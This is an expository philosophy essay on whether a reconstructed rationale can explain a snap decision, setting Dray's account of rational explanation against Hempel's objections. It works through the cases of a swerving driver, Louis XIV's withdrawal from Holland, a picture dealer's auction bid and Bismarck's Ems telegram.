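# Can a reconstructed rationale explain an action the agent never deliberated? The over-intellectualisation objection to rational explanation

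## Explaining an action by the agent's reasons

A rational explanation accounts for what someone did by showing that, given the person's beliefs, aims and principles, it was the thing to do. The philosopher William Dray introduced the term in this sense in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) to describe how historians explain the acts of individuals. The explainer reconstructs a calculation that leads from the agent's aims and circumstances to the act, and offers it as the answer to why the agent acted. People also explain the acts of colleagues, politicians and themselves this way, even when the agent acted at once without reasoning anything through. Critics complain that the explanation then credits agents with thinking they never did, which is known as the over-intellectualisation objection.

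A driver is doing thirty miles an hour down a street of parked cars when a child steps out fifteen metres ahead, a little over a second away. He swerves into the other lane and misses her. When a police officer asks why he swerved, he immediately answers that there was a child in the road, that he could not have stopped in time, and that the other lane was empty. These are good reasons, but he did not go through them before he acted, because he started turning the wheel as soon as he saw the child.

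Do his reasons explain the swerve, or only show that swerving was a good idea? Most people would say he swerved because of the child. They might be less sure that he did so partly because the lane was empty, since he may have seen it at a glance or noticed it only once he was in it.

### What a "why" can ask for

The officer's question could be a request for several things. An insurer who asks why the driver swerved may want to know whether swerving was justified, given that he might have hit an oncoming car. A sceptical witness may want evidence that he swerved at all, such as tyre marks. Carl Hempel, the philosopher of science who became Dray's main opponent, distinguishes requests for evidence from requests for explanation in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). In his example, someone remarks that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music, and a listener who replies "why?" is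 asking for grounds for believing it. Someone who asks for an explanation takes it for granted that the thing happened and wants to know what accounts for it.

A reason can explain an action without justifying it. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* borrows Quentin Gibson's example of a man who carefully walks round a ladder because he believes, on no evidence, that walking under it would bring him bad luck. His superstition explains the detour but does little to justify it. Hempel also gives the opposite case, quoting John Passmore's point that a good reason can be offered in defence of an act "without having in fact the slightest influence on us". Dray recognised the difference too, though he thought that justifying and explaining overlap more than Hempel allowed. He held that a historian need not show that there was good reason for what the agent did, only that the agent had reasons, and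 that they really were reasons from the agent's point of view.

We can see Passmore's point by adding a second driver. He is on the same street at the same speed and sees the same child, but at that instant a wasp stings his neck and his arm jerks the wheel. The car moves exactly as the first one did. He had every reason to swerve that the first driver had, and those reasons justify the movement just as well, but they don't explain it, because the sting made his arm jerk. An agent can therefore have a reason without acting for it, and citing even a good reason does not establish that the agent acted for it. If the sting was slight and the fright was great, this driver might tell the officer the same story as the first driver and believe it. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that did not lead to the act. Hempel quotes a similar warning about historical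 figures from the psychologist G. Watson, who wrote in 1940 that biography and autobiography tend to present "good" reasons in place of "real" ones.

Purposive action is behaviour directed at an end. The jerk of the arm in the wasp case had no end, whereas the driver swerved to avoid the child and would have steered the other way if she had stepped out from the opposite pavement. Yet he did not deliberate, if deliberating means consciously weighing considerations before acting. A driver who hears on the radio that the road ahead is closed, thinks about two ways round, and turns off at the next junction acts both purposively and deliberately. A snap decision is a purposive act that the agent chooses at once, without deliberation.

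Dray thought, plausibly, that much intelligent conduct is undeliberated. But philosophers have not settled how to classify some of the conduct that involves little thought. Hempel mentions driving through heavy traffic, using a sewing machine and performing an operation as things that people learn with a good deal of conscious thought and later do with almost none. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, notes that many regard acting out of habit as a form of reflex, which would put it closer to the wasp case than to the swerve. He instead treats it as a kind of agency, and as an exception to the common idea that acting freely means acting on one's view of what one ought to do. The swerve is something the driver did; if it were a mere reflex, the question of whether his reasons explained it would not arise.

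### Laws and the historians

In the 1950s the leading philosophical account of explanation gave reasons no special place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* describes Hempel as the principal proponent of this "covering law" theory, which holds that we explain an event by deriving it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. One of Hempel's examples comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing up when he took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped, and shrank back inside. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed the soap film outwards. Then the glass cooled and the air contracted.

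Written out in full, such an explanation is an argument. Its premises are statements of particular fact C₁, …, Cₖ (the suds were hotter than the room, the plate was wet) and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ (the gas laws, laws about heat exchange, the elastic behaviour of soap film). Its conclusion E is that the bubbles grew and shrank. Anyone who had known the premises could have expected the bubbles to do this, and in Hempel's view that is how the premises make us understand why they did. If the laws are statistical, the premises make the event highly probable instead of certain.

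The laws are essential, because without the gas laws the warming of the air is just something that happened before the bubbles grew. Not every true generalisation can play this role. Suppose that every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald. This does not explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald, and it gives no support to the claim that Robert Crocker would be bald if he joined. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure does support claims about how an unheated gas would have behaved if it had been heated.

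Hempel and Karl Popper held that historians' explanations must have this structure too. Popper put forward the model in 1935 and later applied it to history in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*; Hempel's paper on general laws in history appeared in 1942. Historians hardly ever state a law. According to Dray, Popper thought this was because the laws are usually too trivial to mention. If we explain Caesar's decision to cross the Rubicon by his ambition and energy, we rely on some psychological generalisation that no psychologist would bother to write down. Hempel added that the laws are often hard to formulate precisely, so historians offer an "explanation sketch" that further research could fill in.

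Many historians and sympathetic philosophers thought this misdescribed historical work. Herbert Butterfield wrote that the historian must see the people of the past from the inside. R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and archaeologist, held that the historian looks for the thought an event expresses, and that finding that thought is enough to understand the event. Hempel still held that imagining oneself in someone's place might suggest a hypothesis, but that the hypothesis would need testing like any other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), Collingwood's work became central to the debate about explanation in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly through Dray's interpretation, where it was used to counter Hempel's claim that all the sciences share one method.

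A remark by the historian G. M. Trevelyan illustrates the dispute. Given the smoke over London, he writes, it is no wonder that King William, who had weak lungs, lived at Hampton Court when he could and at Kensington when he must. Dray asks whether this means that anyone in William's position would have done so, or that any *sensible* person would have. On the first reading a generalisation about people explains William's choice, while on the second the explanation works by showing the point of living at Hampton Court. Trevelyan's words fit both readings. In practice, the difficulty about undeliberated action is most awkward in history, because the historian cannot question William. Letters and dispatches may show what he believed and wanted, but they will seldom show whether he deliberated about where to live.

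According to *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a retrospective essay on Dray's book, philosophers no longer accept the covering-law model. The essay cites simple counterexamples, unclarity about what counts as a law, and the fact that people who explain things rarely deduce anything. The case against rational explanation still stands, because the two objections that concern the swerving driver do not depend on any premise about laws.

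### Two objections under one name

Neither Dray nor Hempel uses the term "over-intellectualisation" in the passages where they dispute the explanation of undeliberated acts. Dray admits that talk of the agent's calculation "may in itself be misleading", and Hempel calls the calculation "fictitious". One documented use of the term comes from a different debate, about nonhuman animals. Susan Hurley, in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), argues that "we should not overintellectualize the mind". On her account, an animal can have reasons for action that are tied to a particular context, even if it lacks full conceptual abilities and cannot freely use what it knows in other inferences. She objects to demanding too much intellect before anyone may speak of reasons at all, which is nearly the reverse of Hempel's worry. Her view gives Dray's position some support, because if a creature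 can act for a reason without much inferential power, a driver can presumably do so without running through an inference.

Applied to rational explanation, the name covers two separate complaints. The fiction objection concerns whether the calculation can account for the act:

1. The agent acted without going through any calculation from aims and circumstances to the act.
2. A rational explanation cites such a calculation as what accounts for the act.
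3. A calculation that never took place cannot account for why an act was done.
4. So the rational explanation does not explain why the agent acted.

In the driver's case, premise 1 is true by stipulation. Premise 3 is hard to deny if "account for" means anything like "bring about". Premise 2 is the most open to dispute. When the driver says "there was a child in the road", he mentions a child but does not obviously claim that he went through an argument about her.

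The indistinguishability objection starts from a claim that Dray made himself, that a calculation could be constructed for any purposive act, at whatever level of conscious deliberation:

1. For every purposive act, deliberate or not, someone can construct a calculation that shows it as the thing to do.
2. If a calculation is available for deliberate acts and snap decisions alike, its availability for a given act is no evidence of which kind of act it was.
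3. A rational explanation offers the calculation and nothing further that bears on the matter.
4. So citing the calculation cannot show whether the act was deliberate.

Premise 2 follows from probability theory. K stands for the claim that a calculation can be constructed for this act. If Dray is right, P(K | deliberate) and P(K | snap) both equal 1. Learning K multiplies the odds that the act was deliberate by the ratio of these probabilities. That ratio is 1, so the odds do not change.

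A defender of rational explanation can answer either objection without answering the other. Suppose he rejects premise 2 of the fiction objection. He says that the explanation names the considerations the driver responded to, and that the calculation shows how they bear on the act without reporting an inner event. If this works, the fiction objection fails and the driver's reasons do explain the swerve. But suppose another motorist, whose brakes have failed, sees the child from far off, thinks it over and steers into the empty lane. The explanation of his action would be word for word the same, so the indistinguishability objection is as strong as before. That objection does not depend on the act being undeliberated. The man who turned off because of the road closure did weigh his options, so the fiction objection does not apply to the explanation of his turn, but nobody could tell from the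 calculation alone that he had weighed anything.

In the reverse case, someone denies Dray's claim by holding that a calculation is well founded only if there is a fact about what the agent would have weighed, given time, and that for real snap decisions there is often no such fact. On this view, nothing settles whether the swerving driver would have taken the empty lane into account. If well-founded calculations existed only for deliberate acts, citing one would be a sign of deliberation, and the first premise of the indistinguishability objection would be false. The fiction objection would be unaffected, because anyone who offered the driver's list to the officer as a calculation that produced the swerve would be citing something that did not occur.

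The objections also differ in severity. If the fiction objection is sound, the explanation fails. The indistinguishability objection shows only that the explanation leaves open whether the agent deliberated, and a correct explanation can leave many questions open. Whether this matters depends on what the inquirer wants to know. The police officer may not care whether the driver thought first, but a court trying to establish premeditation does, and so does a historian who wonders whether Caesar had planned to cross the Rubicon or decided on the bank.

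## How a calculation is reconstructed for an agent who did not make it

In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV of France stopped threatening Holland with his army. This left William of Orange, the Dutch leader and Louis's enemy, free to sail for England, where he took the throne from James II, a king under French patronage. Trevelyan called the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life and asked why he made it. Dray uses Trevelyan's answer as his opening example of a rational explanation.

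Louis acted partly out of annoyance, because James had just refused his help and advice. But Trevelyan adds that Louis "also calculated" that if William landed, England would have civil war and long troubles, as it always seemed to, and he could meanwhile "conquer Europe at leisure". Trevelyan quotes the historian Lord Acton, who wrote that Louis had wanted for twenty years to neutralise England through internal quarrels, and was glad to have the Dutch out of the way while he struck at the Emperor Leopold in Germany.

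If Trevelyan is right, Louis thought the matter through, so Dray takes his model from an act that involved calculation and then extends it to people who acted without calculating.

### Matching the act with a calculation

Dray's remarks imply an order of work. The historian begins with what would have been reasonable by his own standards or those of his society. On the obvious facts, Louis should have left his troops where they were, because they gave William a reason to stay at home. Louis withdrew them, and for Dray this mismatch prompts the request for an explanation. The historian then looks for ways in which Louis's circumstances, beliefs, purposes or principles differed from what one would have assumed. Each difference he adds needs "positive evidence that the agent was not like-minded with us". He stops when the considerations he has assembled make the withdrawal the thing to have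 done. Dray calls this point a "logical equilibrium" between action and calculation.

Written out, Louis's calculation would run roughly as follows:

1. Louis wants to defeat the Emperor in Germany without interference from England or the Dutch.
2. If he stops threatening Holland, William will be able to invade England.
3. If William invades, a long civil war will keep both England and the Dutch busy.
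4. While they are busy, Louis can fight in Germany undisturbed.
5. So the thing to do is to stop threatening Holland.

Line 3 was false. The revolution in England proved unexpectedly solid, and the long civil war Louis had counted on did not come. But if a historian corrected the line, the calculation would no longer explain what Louis did, since he would have had every reason to keep William at home if he had foreseen the outcome. The calculation has to contain the belief as Louis held it. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* accepts this, noting that historians often have to assume that an agent was ill-informed in order to present his act as rational, and that they may be able to show this "on independent grounds".

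Those independent grounds matter because, for any act, some combination of beliefs and aims would make it the thing to do. Suppose Louis wanted to see James punished for his ingratitude and believed that William would do the punishing. The withdrawal fits this calculation equally well, and Trevelyan's remark about Louis's annoyance gives it some support. Choosing between the two calculations therefore requires evidence about Louis's aims that does not come from the withdrawal itself, such as Acton's claim about the previous twenty years.

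*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* raises this worry about the whole method. It suggests that, because historians choose the beliefs and principles to fit the act, the necessity that seems to link reasons and act may lie only in the historian's reasoning and not in the world. Dray would reply that the procedure corrects itself. To understand Disraeli, a historian reads his dispatches, letters and speeches, and any of them may undermine a calculation that had seemed to work. A letter in which Louis predicted a quick victory for William would remove line 3, and the remaining lines would no longer support the withdrawal. Dray says outright that being able to go through a calculation does not guarantee that the explanation is correct.

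This is a fair reply where the record is detailed. But in those cases the evidence supports the explanation, and the match shows only that the explanation has the right form. Someone who acts in a second or two, such as a driver who swerves, leaves much less evidence of this kind.

Dray also suggests what a calculation should include. The historian Élie Halévy wrote that low wages and expensive bread caused a strike at Newcastle in 1816. Dray says that to defend this claim, we have to fill in the strikers' circumstances and beliefs until we can say that without the low wages and expensive bread, they would not have had enough reason to strike. By this standard, the expected civil war belongs in Louis's calculation and his annoyance with James does not, because the calculation supports withdrawal without it. Yet Louis may still have withdrawn largely because he was annoyed, so what the calculation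 needs may differ from what moved him.

An agent's principles are harder to check than his beliefs. For Dray, a principle of action prescribes what to do in a certain kind of situation, whereas a law describes what happens. A single gas that failed to expand when heated would count against the law that gases do. But a man who believes in keeping his promises may break a few and still hold the principle, which continues to explain the promises he keeps. Dray concedes that frequent breaches would make us doubt that the man holds the principle, but thinks they would not strictly refute the claim that he does.

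*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* argues that this leaves no clear standard for testing principles, and this is a serious objection. If an explainer may count every kept promise as evidence for the principle and excuse every broken one, he can attribute almost any principle to almost anyone. The explainer would do better to look for other signs, such as whether the man apologises when he breaks his word or criticises friends who break theirs.

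### Reasons the historian can work through

Suppose a historian found a note in which Louis wrote that he had withdrawn his troops because of a comet. Even if the note were sincere, Dray would not yet call this a rational explanation, because he requires the historian to be able to "work" the agent's calculation. If it turned out that Louis took comets as a warning against campaigns in the north, the historian could follow the reasoning, however silly he found it. The reasons must be good in the sense that the act would have been the thing to do if things had been as the agent supposed.

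Dray concludes that such explanations contain an element of appraisal. "The thing to have done" is a value term, and someone who asks for an explanation of an act often wants to know in what way it was appropriate. Hempel would replace the appraisal with an empirical claim about what rational agents do. Some later philosophers have taken a view closer to Dray's. O'Brien argues in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding* that readers of Svetlana Alexievich's literary non-fiction can gain one particular kind of understanding of what the people in it did only if they rationally evaluate those people's reasons and actions.

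Rational explanations vary in how much unfamiliar material the historian has to supply. At one end of Dray's scale, the agent did exactly what we would have done. Further along, we need to hear about unusual circumstances, then mistaken beliefs, then purposes and principles we do not share. Towards the far end, we may be able to explain an act but hesitate to say that we understand it. Dray observes that if the agent's principles are revolting, we may say that we see how he figured it out but cannot understand his acting that way.

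The phrase "the thing to have done" also suggests that only one act fits a given set of beliefs and aims, which is often untrue. In an example from Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, you may draw one metal ball from either of two urns and keep it. The first urn contains platinum and lead balls and the second gold and silver, in proportions you do not know. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead in the ratio 1000 : 100 : 10 : 1. Under the maximin rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is best, so you draw from the second urn, since silver is worth more than lead. Under the maximax rule, you choose the option whose best outcome is best, so you draw from the first, since platinum is worth more than gold. The choice differs even though your information and valuations are the same. Hempel thinks that the rules express different degrees of caution or boldness, and that there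 is little prospect of finding a single standard of rationality to decide between them.

Louis's choice had a similar structure. Withdrawing would at best give him a free hand in Germany and at worst unite England and Holland against him. If keeping up the threat led to something in between, a cautious king would have kept it up and a bold one would have withdrawn, with the same aims and the same uncertainty about England. Trevelyan happens to resolve this by adding that Louis thought it "impossible" that a conflict between James and William would fail to give him an opportunity. If Louis had ruled out the worst outcome, the cautious and bold rules would both recommend withdrawing.

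A reconstruction needs to state how sure the agent was and, if he was unsure, how willing he was to take risks. Historians may be able to find this out for a king who left a long correspondence. If the agent acted at once, it may be unclear whether he had any definite degree of confidence in the considerations the explainer lists.

### A presumption that evidence can defeat

Dray thinks we are entitled to presume that an action will have a rational explanation if we study it closely enough. We do not base this presumption on evidence about the particular act, but such evidence can defeat it. So when the first calculation does not fit the action, we should look for further, perhaps odd, beliefs before we give up. We may even attribute unconscious motives, as psychoanalysts do more freely than historians.

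Dray does not think that every action has a rationale. To insist on that before seeing the evidence is "just a dogma", unless one defines "action" in a way that makes it true. He quotes the historian I. D. Jones on the confused year before Charles II returned to England, when General Monck went from Cromwellian to Republican to Presbyterian to Royalist. Jones finds "no logic or reason" in that year's events and says they need a psychologist's analysis. Dray thinks Jones gives up his responsibility too quickly, since a historian should use a psychological theory if one is necessary and available. But he agrees that explanations that don't give a rationale have their place: "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must." He accepts such an explanation himself for some of Oliver Cromwell's impulsive decisions.

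It is sensible to look for reasons first, since people usually have some. But Dray also regards a successful match as "a proper stopping place", and an inquirer who stops there is unlikely to find the evidence that would defeat the presumption of a reason. In the case of the driver whose arm jerked when a wasp stung him, the police officer presumes that the driver had a reason, finds that a child was in the road and the other lane was empty, and has a perfect match. If nobody mentions the wasp, nothing prompts the officer to look further, even though the presumption is open to defeat, as Dray says it should be.

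Unconscious motives make the problem worse. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* asks how we could tell an act with an unconscious rationale from an act with no rationale at all. Dray admits he can't draw a firm boundary. The essay then asks why anyone should risk a misleading rational explanation when explanation by empirical laws is available. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary cases, where we have plenty of evidence that people know what they are trying to achieve, but it is a good question when the only evidence for the motive is the act it is supposed to explain.

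### Acts done in a flash

Historians sometimes attribute calculations to things that could not have made them. They may write that Germany attacked Russia in 1941 because of the threat of Russian encirclement, as if a country had weighed its position. Dray answers that more detailed histories would show that the calculation explains the actions of the individuals who had authority to act for Germany. These people may well have gone through something like it. But when a single person acts without reflection, we cannot attribute the calculation to anyone else.

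Dray himself warns against supposing that the agent must have recited the calculation, aloud or silently, an idea he thinks readers might take from Collingwood's account of how historians re-enact past thought. The agent also need not have deduced his conclusion strictly from premises. Dray thinks we can construct a calculation even where the agent formed no plan beforehand, though he finds it tempting to say that there is none to reconstruct. It is the calculation the agent would have made with more time, or if the right course had not struck him "in a flash", or if someone had asked him afterwards to account for the act. Dray says we explain the act by eliciting "some such calculation".

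These conditions need not all produce the same calculation, though he lists them as if they would. Suppose that Marta, a picture dealer, is at a country auction when a small unsigned river scene she has never seen before comes up at £300. She raises her hand at once and soon buys it for £400. She bids in order to get something she can resell at a profit, but she does not deliberate before raising her hand.

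If she had had five minutes to think, with only the information she already had, she would have remembered that she and her business partner had agreed to spend no more than £1,000 that day, and that she had already spent £800. She would also have remembered that unsigned pictures tend to sit in the shop for a year, and she would not have bid.

Suppose instead that she has only the few seconds before the hammer falls, but the picture does not strike her as a bargain at first sight, so she has to work it out. She notices that the sky is thin and scraped, as in the work of a painter she knows, whose unsigned work she has sold for £900. The bidding is at £300, so she should bid.

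That evening Marta's partner asks why she broke their limit. She says one of their customers collects river scenes, and a man from a London gallery was bidding against her, which shows the picture was worth having. Both statements are true, but she didn't think of the customer until the drive home, and the man from the gallery started bidding only after she did.

The calculation Marta would have made with more time cannot explain her bid, because it recommends against bidding. Even if it had favoured bidding, it might have relied on something she would have thought of only with the extra time. If five minutes' thought had reminded her of the customer, he would have been a good reason to bid, but he need not have had anything to do with her raising her hand. It is also unclear how much time Dray means. In five minutes she could consult her memory, and in a morning she could turn the picture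 over and read the label on the back.

The account she gave her partner is little better. The other bidder cannot have prompted her first bid, since she did not yet know about him, though he may have encouraged her to go on to £400. The customer's influence is less clear. Marta knew about his taste all along, and it might have made her quicker to notice a river scene even though she did not think of him, but what she said that evening does not establish that it did.

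The best candidate is the calculation she would have made in those few seconds, because it holds fixed her aims, her information and the time she had. It also spells out how the look of the picture bore on her bid. But it describes what she would have noticed if she had been unable to rely on her practised eye, which may respond to something else. Perhaps she reacted to the frame, and would have thought about the sky only because skies are easier to put into words. The calculation is therefore a hypothesis about what she responded to. If the hypothesis is true, the calculation can explain her bid, but the fact that she would have reasoned that way does not make it true.

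Dray could reply that he never meant to give three definitions. He ends his list with "&c.", and he may have thought of the conditions as occasions on which an agent would put into words what had been obvious to him. In many cases the conditions would give the same answer. The driver who swerved, for example, would probably have mentioned the child under any of them. But when the answers differ, Dray gives no rule for choosing between them. The match does not provide one either, since the sky and the customer both make Marta's bid look sensible.

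His demand for positive evidence does help. He says evidence that an agent did not know something can upset an equilibrium. Applied to snap decisions, this rules out any consideration the agent learned of only after acting, including the man from the gallery. Dray could accept this restriction without changing the rest of his account. But it still allows everything Marta knew when she raised her hand, which is far more than she can have responded to.

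Dray warns that there are "special dangers" in constructing a calculation after the fact, and that we may have to examine any particular example very critically. He does not say what the dangers are, but Marta's explanation to her partner illustrates two of them, since she used information she acquired later and picked reasons that would excuse her overspending. Historians can also go wrong by being too hard on an agent. Trevelyan remarks that Louis's calculation was less absurd than it looks after the event, and someone who knows how the revolution turned out may find it hard to accept that Louis believed it would fail.

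Agents are in much the same position as observers when they explain their own unreflective acts. Dray says that someone who wants to understand what he did may have to construct a calculation "in exactly the same way" as anyone else would, although he recited nothing to himself at the time. Marta can remember things about the auction that her partner cannot, such as where she was looking, but she cannot remember a calculation because she did not make one.

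## Hempel's objection that the calculation is a fiction

Hempel argues in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* that a calculation cannot explain the bid of Marta, the picture dealer, because she made none before she raised her hand. But he first argues that Dray's model also fails for people who do calculate.

### The premise Dray leaves out

Hempel holds that any answer to the question why something happened must contain information which, if we accepted it as true, would give us good grounds for believing that it did happen. The explanation of Dewey's soap bubbles by the gas laws meets this condition.

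To adapt another of his examples, suppose Henry is about to go out, wants to keep his feet dry, believes the streets are slushy and owns a pair of galoshes. This gives us grounds for believing that it would be rational for Henry to put on his galoshes, but in Hempel's view it gives us none for believing that he did so. Many people don't wear their galoshes on slushy days. To conclude that Henry put his on, we also need to know that he was disposed to do the rational thing.

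Hempel therefore rewrites Dray's explanation as what he calls Schema R. A stands for the agent, C for the kind of situation (including the agent's beliefs, aims and norms), and X for the act.

| Dray's model, as Hempel construes it | Hempel's Schema R |
|---|---|
| A faced a situation of kind C. | A faced a situation of kind C. |
| | A was rational. |
| X is the appropriate response to such a situation. | Every rational agent responds to such a situation by doing X. |
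| So A did X. | So A did X. |

The added premise is not enough by itself. Even if Henry is rational and galoshes are appropriate, it follows that he put them on only if rational people do what is appropriate. So Hempel also replaces Dray's principle, which prescribes an act, with a generalisation about how rational agents behave. The explanation then has the covering-law form that Dray had said such explanations lack. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out a weaker version, which Hempel presented at a symposium published in 1963. In this version, the generalisation is that a rational agent "will probably do x", so the premises make the act likely but do not guarantee it.

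Hempel also argues that a historian could defend the explanation of Louis XIV's withdrawal from the Dutch border by showing that Louis was generally inclined to act that way in such situations, but not by showing that withdrawal was a good idea. Evidence of his inclination would be just as useful if the act offended everybody's standards of rationality. Dray could accept part of this, since he asks only that the reasons be good ones if things were as the agent supposed. But he would still insist that a historian who cannot see any sense in the act has not understood it, however reliably Louis did such things.

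In his contribution to the same symposium, "The Historical Explanation of Actions Reconsidered", Dray asked whether an event can be completely explained without a law from which it could be deduced, and so "without showing that it had to happen". Hempel replies that statistical explanations do this, and that they are not failed attempts at something stricter. This answers Dray's question about necessity. But Dray had added that the explanation might be complete "in a different sense", and showing that the act was probable instead of certain does not obviously make it so. Someone who asks why Henry put on his galoshes already knows that he did and, by Hempel's own account of requests for explanation, is not looking for evidence of it. He may want to know why putting them on seemed to Henry worth doing.

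Hempel's condition still has a purpose, which is to exclude good reasons that had no influence on the agent, but Schema R does not exclude them either. Suppose a man takes the same train home every evening. Tonight, as it pulls into his station, he sees an old friend on the platform and jumps out to greet her. He knew it was his stop, he wanted to get home, and he is a rational man who would have got out there anyway. With these facts, Schema R gives us excellent grounds for believing that he got out, but we have cited the wrong reason, since he got out to see his friend. Donald Davidson made the difference between having a reason and acting because of it the central problem in his account of action.

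So Hempel is right that Dray's two premises leave something out, but the rationality of the agent is not all that is missing.

### Brittle glass and rational people

Hempel's account of what it means to call somebody a rational agent builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's discussion of dispositions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). We can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it, or by saying that the glass was brittle. Brittleness is a standing tendency of the glass to shatter when struck, not a second event that took place just before the window broke. Citing such a tendency gives a dispositional explanation.

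Hempel accepts the distinction but thinks that each explanation needs the other. The stone would not have broken a steel plate, and brittle windows can last for centuries if nobody throws anything at them. The full explanation has three premises:

1. The pane was sharply struck at time *t*.
2. The pane was brittle at time *t*.
3. Any brittle object breaks if it is sharply struck.

One might object that the third premise merely defines "brittle" and so is not a law of nature. Hempel concedes that this has some force where a disposition amounts to one kind of behaviour. It has less where the disposition shows itself in several ways, as magnetism does. If one end of an iron bar attracts the north pole of a compass needle and the other end repels it, the bar is magnetic. If a bar is magnetic, iron filings will cling to its ends. Together these statements imply that bars which pass the compass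 test will also pick up filings. An experiment could disprove this, so the statements cannot both be true merely by definition.

Hempel considers rationality a trait of this second kind, which he calls "broadly dispositional". Like magnetism, it has many symptoms, but a rational agent is disposed to respond to his own beliefs and aims, which Hempel also regards as broadly dispositional. We can describe what makes a man with a pollen allergy sneeze without mentioning his thoughts, whereas Henry puts on his galoshes in response to slush only if he believes it is there. Even then, he won't put them on if he doesn't mind wet feet or is in too much of a hurry.

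This creates a problem with evidence. If Henry goes out in his slippers, he may not know about the slush, or he may not care about his feet. We can use his behaviour to test our claims about his beliefs and aims only in combination. It seems we could always keep the assumption that he is rational by changing one or the other. The second premise of Schema R could then never be false, and we would learn nothing about Henry from it.

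Hempel replies that we sometimes have better evidence for an agent's beliefs and aims than for his rationality. A person may overlook something he knows, forget part of what he wants, or make a logical mistake in working out what to do. We expect such lapses when people are tired, upset or short of time.

This is a sensible reply, but it makes snap decisions harder to explain. Marta forgot that she and her partner had agreed on a limit of £1,000, and she bid. She was not rational at that moment, judged by everything she believed and wanted, so we cannot use Schema R to explain her bid, even though she bid for a reason.

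### Bismarck's telegram

Counting only some of Marta's beliefs would avoid this result, but it is hard to say which. Hempel observes that a man who believes seven and five make twelve presumably also believes that seven speckled hens and five more make twelve speckled hens, though he may never have thought about the hens. He cannot believe everything that follows from his beliefs, because then no one would need mathematicians to work out what follows. Hempel finds the boundary "puzzling and obscure", and concludes that a theory of rational action cannot start from a person's total set of beliefs.

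He proposes a narrower model, the *consciously rational agent*, whose action is rational relative to the beliefs and aims that he consciously takes into account in deciding. The model would help with the man on the train. If he was thinking about his friend and not about getting home, only the friend belongs in the explanation. But the model helps because it requires conscious thought, which snap decisions lack.

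Hempel tests the model on an act that began a war. In 1870 a German prince of the Hohenzollern family was a candidate for the Spanish throne, and France objected. Otto von Bismarck, who directed Prussian policy, had hoped the quarrel would give him grounds for a war with France, but the prince withdrew. A French emissary then asked King William of Prussia, at the spa town of Ems, to rule out any future candidacy. The king declined, reported the exchange to Bismarck in a telegram that showed no sign of offence, and let him decide whether to publish it.

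Bismarck published a shortened version that made it seem the king had insulted the emissary. His memoirs give his reasons. He thought Prussia would lose its honour without a war, and that the loss of prestige would hold back the creation of a German empire under Prussian leadership. A national war would help unite the German states, and the chief of the General Staff had told him there was nothing to gain by waiting. He also wanted France to be the attacker, and expected the edited text to act as "a red rag upon the Gallic bull". The French cabinet ordered mobilisation.

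A historian could hardly ask for a better case. Bismarck appears to have coolly considered three options (publishing the edited text, publishing the original and publishing nothing) and chosen the only one he expected to work. The explanation covers only why he acted on the idea of editing the telegram, not why the idea occurred to him. Even so, Hempel finds that it does not strictly satisfy his model, because the list of options is unlikely to be complete. Bismarck must have considered other ways of cutting the text, and he may briefly have thought of sending the information to Prussian embassies without giving it to the press.

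A historian might answer that Bismarck evidently thought less of these alternatives, since he did not choose them. Hempel points out that the historian would then be inferring Bismarck's expectations from the assumption that he acted rationally, and so could not use them to show that he did.

Hempel thinks the model fits better when a competent engineer looks for the best solution to a design problem that specifies the permitted solutions, the probabilities, the values of the outcomes and the rule for choosing. We can then predict the engineer's answer by solving the problem ourselves. In general, the model fits well only if the problem is clear and fairly simple, and the person is clever enough to solve it and can think without disturbance. Hempel compares this to real gases, which obey the simple gas laws closely at high temperature and low pressure. Most decisions are not made under such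 conditions, and a driver with only a second to act is especially far from them.

A passage Hempel quotes contains a further misfit that he does not discuss. Bismarck writes that "considerations, conscious and unconscious" strengthened his opinion. If he was right about himself, some of what moved him in a carefully considered decision never entered his deliberations. A model restricted to conscious considerations would then give no account of Marta and only an incomplete account of Bismarck.

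The philosopher Howard Adelman complained in 1974 that Dray and Hempel share a mistaken picture of decisions. Both describe an agent who has a fixed objective, reviews the circumstances and likely consequences, and chooses one action from several. But in their own historical examples, the question is usually whether to do some particular thing. Adelman suggests that such an agent compares the action's probable consequences with a whole set of objectives, and acts if the circumstances look opportune.

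Adelman's account does suit Bismarck. He already wanted a war when the telegram arrived with permission to publish it, and he had to decide whether to take the chance. If so, it matters less that we cannot list every alternative he considered. The account also suits Marta, who was deciding whether to bid on one picture, not which of the day's pictures to buy. However, she did not compare the purchase with her objectives or with other purchases. Adelman describes what people decide more accurately, but someone who acts in a flash has not made his kind of comparison either.

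### Acts without a calculation

Hempel comes to such people near the end of his discussion. He agrees that many purposive acts involve no prior deliberation and that we often explain them by reasons all the same. He then takes up Dray's proposal that we explain them by a calculation the agent would have made with more time, or if someone had asked for an account afterwards. He finds the explanatory value of such a calculation "puzzling", and argues roughly as follows:

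1. The agent decided in a flash, so she went through no argument at the time.
2. Therefore considerations of what was appropriate or rational played no part in shaping her decision.
3. Therefore an explanation that cites such considerations is fictitious.

Neither the calculation Marta would have made at leisure nor the one she produced for her partner that evening took place before she raised her hand, so neither could have led her to raise it.

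The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. The driver who swerved went through no argument, but the child's position clearly shaped what he did, since he would have steered the other way if she had come from the opposite pavement. Whether the second step follows depends on what we mean by a consideration. If we mean a step in conscious reasoning, the second step follows, but it adds almost nothing to the first and leaves open whether the driver responded to the child and to the empty lane. If we mean something the agent was responding to, the second step is a substantial claim about snap decisions, and the absence of an argument does not establish it.

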